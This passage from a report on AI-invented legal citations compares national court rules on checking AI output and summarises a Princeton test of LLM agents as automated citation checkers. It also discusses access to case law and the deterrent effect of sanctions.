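|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 2024 | Verify, and show the parties where AI output appears | Higher courts and disciplinary bodies |
| Brazil, 2025 | Verify; the court records the use and reports incidents | National committee, without disciplinary powers |
| US federal courts, 2025 | Verify, as a recommendation | Each court |
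| California, 2025 | Take reasonable steps to verify | Each court |
| England and Wales, 2025 | Take personal responsibility for the text | Mainly the judge |
| South Korea, 2026 | Nothing new, but a lookup tool is available | Courts, through planned fines for lawyers |
| Gujarat tax department, 2026 | Verify, and reproduce the original paragraph | Gujarat High Court, through contempt |

Only the Gujarat instructions require a step that leaves evidence in the decision itself that someone opened the source. The disclosure Colombia requires shows that AI was used, but not that anyone checked the source. A general duty to verify can still help afterwards, because officials can't claim that nobody told them to check.

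No published study appears to have measured whether any of these rules reduces invented law in official decisions. This would be easiest to measure in Brazil, where researchers could take random samples of rulings with and without a record of AI use and look up every citation. If courts introduced a new checking rule at different times, the same method would show whether errors fell first in the courts that started early.

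### The Princeton test of automated checkers

Many officials lack the time to follow a rule that requires them to open every source. Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested whether software could do some of the work. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They then added the 300 chatbot answers about court holdings that they had checked by hand. The resulting 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error.

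The researchers used 390 of the excerpts to test five models. Each model worked as an agent, a program that chooses its next step based on what it has found so far. It could look up a citation in CourtListener, search the web, open a decision and search its text. It kept a list of the citations, quotations and holdings it had confirmed, and it had to stop after 30 steps.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did best of the five. It found 84.4 percent of the errors, a figure known as recall, and had an F1 score of 55.0 percent. The F1 score combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of a checker's warnings that are correct:

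F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is high only if both parts are high. A checker that flagged every passage would have perfect recall but poor precision, and its F1 score would be low. Since both of GPT-5's figures describe the same excerpts, they also reveal its precision:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

The researchers report that 40.8 percent of the warnings were correct, so about six in ten were false alarms. The next table converts their results to numbers per 100 errors. It includes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which they tested separately with the model Opus 4.8.

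| Checker | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84 | 16 | 122 | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58 | 42 | 100 | 45.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | 20 | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | 33 | 329 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 59 | 301 | 18.6% |

Claude Code has the best F1 score but misses more than twice as many errors as GPT-5. GPT-5 finds about 22 more errors but raises 103 more false alarms, so in this test it is the better choice if a missed error is at least five times as bad as a false alarm.

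False alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary documents than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations were false, because ordinary documents contain far fewer errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are false, and the checkers wrongly flag the same share of sound citations as they did in the test. GPT-5 would find 17 of the errors and raise about 390 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 13 and raise about 60. GPT-5 would be the better choice only if a missed error were more than about 75 times as bad as a false alarm. A missed error may be that bad in a tax assessment or a murder case, but an official who has checked 20 false alarms in a row may not open the source for the next warning.

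### Errors that checkers find and miss

The results differ greatly by kind of error. The table gives the share that each model found.

| Kind of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Name and number of different cases | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 19% | 19% |
| False quotation | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| Misstated content | 83% | 60% | 46% |

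A good model with a database is therefore very good at checking whether a cited case exists. But the perfect scores for non-existent citations probably overstate the models' ability. Those citations used series of law reports that do not exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", so a program with a list of real series could have caught them without searching for the case. Most invented cases, including the four in the Vijayawada order, are cited to a real series. The results for mismatched names are more convincing, because both the name and the number belonged to real cases.

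The false quotations in the test were harder to catch than many in real cases, because the researchers changed only one or two words to synonyms. The Essel tribunal credited whole invented paragraphs to real judgments, and a text search would probably expose those.

Misstated content matters most for the outcome of a case, and GPT-5 missed about one in six such errors. The test covered only citations to court decisions, so it does not show whether a checker would have noticed that the Fresno judge had misread a statute or that the Mississippi order named people who were not in the lawsuit.

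Length is another obstacle. Half of the excerpts had no more than two citations, yet GPT-5 needed 15.3 steps on average and reached the limit of 30 in 29.5 percent of them. It often repeated failed searches. More than a third of the missed errors that the researchers analysed came from running out of steps. The longest brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations, so a checker for whole documents would have to be much more efficient or have a far larger budget.

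Price is less of an obstacle when the task is matching a passage to a holding. In the original version of Demir's test, where the right holding was always on the list, the decision model pplx-decider chose it 88.1 percent of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it 88.2 percent of the time, at about 55 times the price. A court could afford to run a model like pplx-decider on every citation and have a person check the doubtful ones. But the model only compares a passage with a short list of possible holdings, so something else has to retrieve the decision first.

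### Paid access to case law

American court decisions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. CourtListener, which is free, also does not show whether a decision is still good law. PACER, the federal courts' system, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues cite commercial prices of up to $100 per search.

These gaps caused both false alarms and missed errors in the test. The excerpts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as false, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof that the citation was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and confirmed 40 of the citations in other ways, for example by finding a later decision that cited the same case.

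Wrong page numbers in citations were hard to detect because the official page numbers of many decisions come from commercial publishers, and free copies often omit them. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents opened had no page numbers or no usable text, so even a better model could not have confirmed a cited page from those copies.

American judges usually have Westlaw or Lexis, so a lack of access does not explain why they missed invented cases. The cost of access matters more for the people their decisions affect. In the known incidents, the side harmed by the false material usually found the error, and someone without a subscription may be unable to do that. Opening the databases to the public would make it easier for that side to check citations, and would also make free automated checkers more accurate.

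### Punishment and easier checking

American courts have relied mainly on penalties for lawyers and litigants, and have made those penalties heavier. A federal court in Indiana explained in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Liu and colleagues argue that sanctions come too late, fall unevenly and do not remove the causes.

Recorded cases have grown along with sanctions, but this does not show that sanctions fail to deter, because far more people now write legal documents with AI. Judges may also be imposing heavier fines because they see more false citations. Lawyers who look up every case after reading about a fine do not appear in the records.

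A proper test would compare similar courts that began to impose heavy fines at different times, and look up the citations in a random sample of filings from each. Even the basic figures needed for such a test are missing. The Administrative Office told Grassley that it does not systematically track judges' responses to AI errors in filings, and that it collects data on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases.

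A simple calculation shows why both approaches could work. Suppose checking a document costs a lawyer $100 in time, the document has a 12 percent chance of containing a false citation, and a court notices one false citation in ten and fines the lawyer $5,000. The expected fine is 0.12 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $60, so a lawyer who thinks only of money skips the check. Doubling the fine to $10,000 or cutting the cost of the check to $50 would make checking worthwhile. These figures are invented, and most lawyers also care about their clients and reputations.

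The expected penalty is usually much lower for officials. In Hannah Payne's case, the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended the prosecutor but did not sanction the judge. Judges seldom face fines, so we could learn little about them from evidence that fines work on lawyers. The threat of contempt in Gujarat is unusual and too recent to have produced useful evidence.

Punishment can also encourage people to hide what they did. The New Jersey intern, who used ChatGPT despite a ban, told nobody. It would be better to punish officials for failing to check a citation than for using AI, and to be more lenient with those who report an error promptly. Brazil's monitoring without discipline follows a similar idea.

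The benefits of easier checking are also unproven for officials. The closest evidence is the Los Angeles trial, in which law students caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes when the relevant passage was on the same screen. But unlike fines, easier checking can help people who never suspected the citation. If a drafting tool shows the cited paragraph next to the sentence that relies on it, they may notice that the two do not match.

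Free case-law search also makes punishment fairer. A Canadian tribunal can reasonably criticise someone for not searching CanLII, but Americans have no free equivalent. Liu and colleagues fear that heavy penalties will drive people without a lawyer away from AI altogether. South Korea may soon provide better evidence on both easier checking and penalties. It opened its lookup tool in February 2026, before the planned fines, so researchers could measure the effect of the tool alone and then the added effect of the fines.
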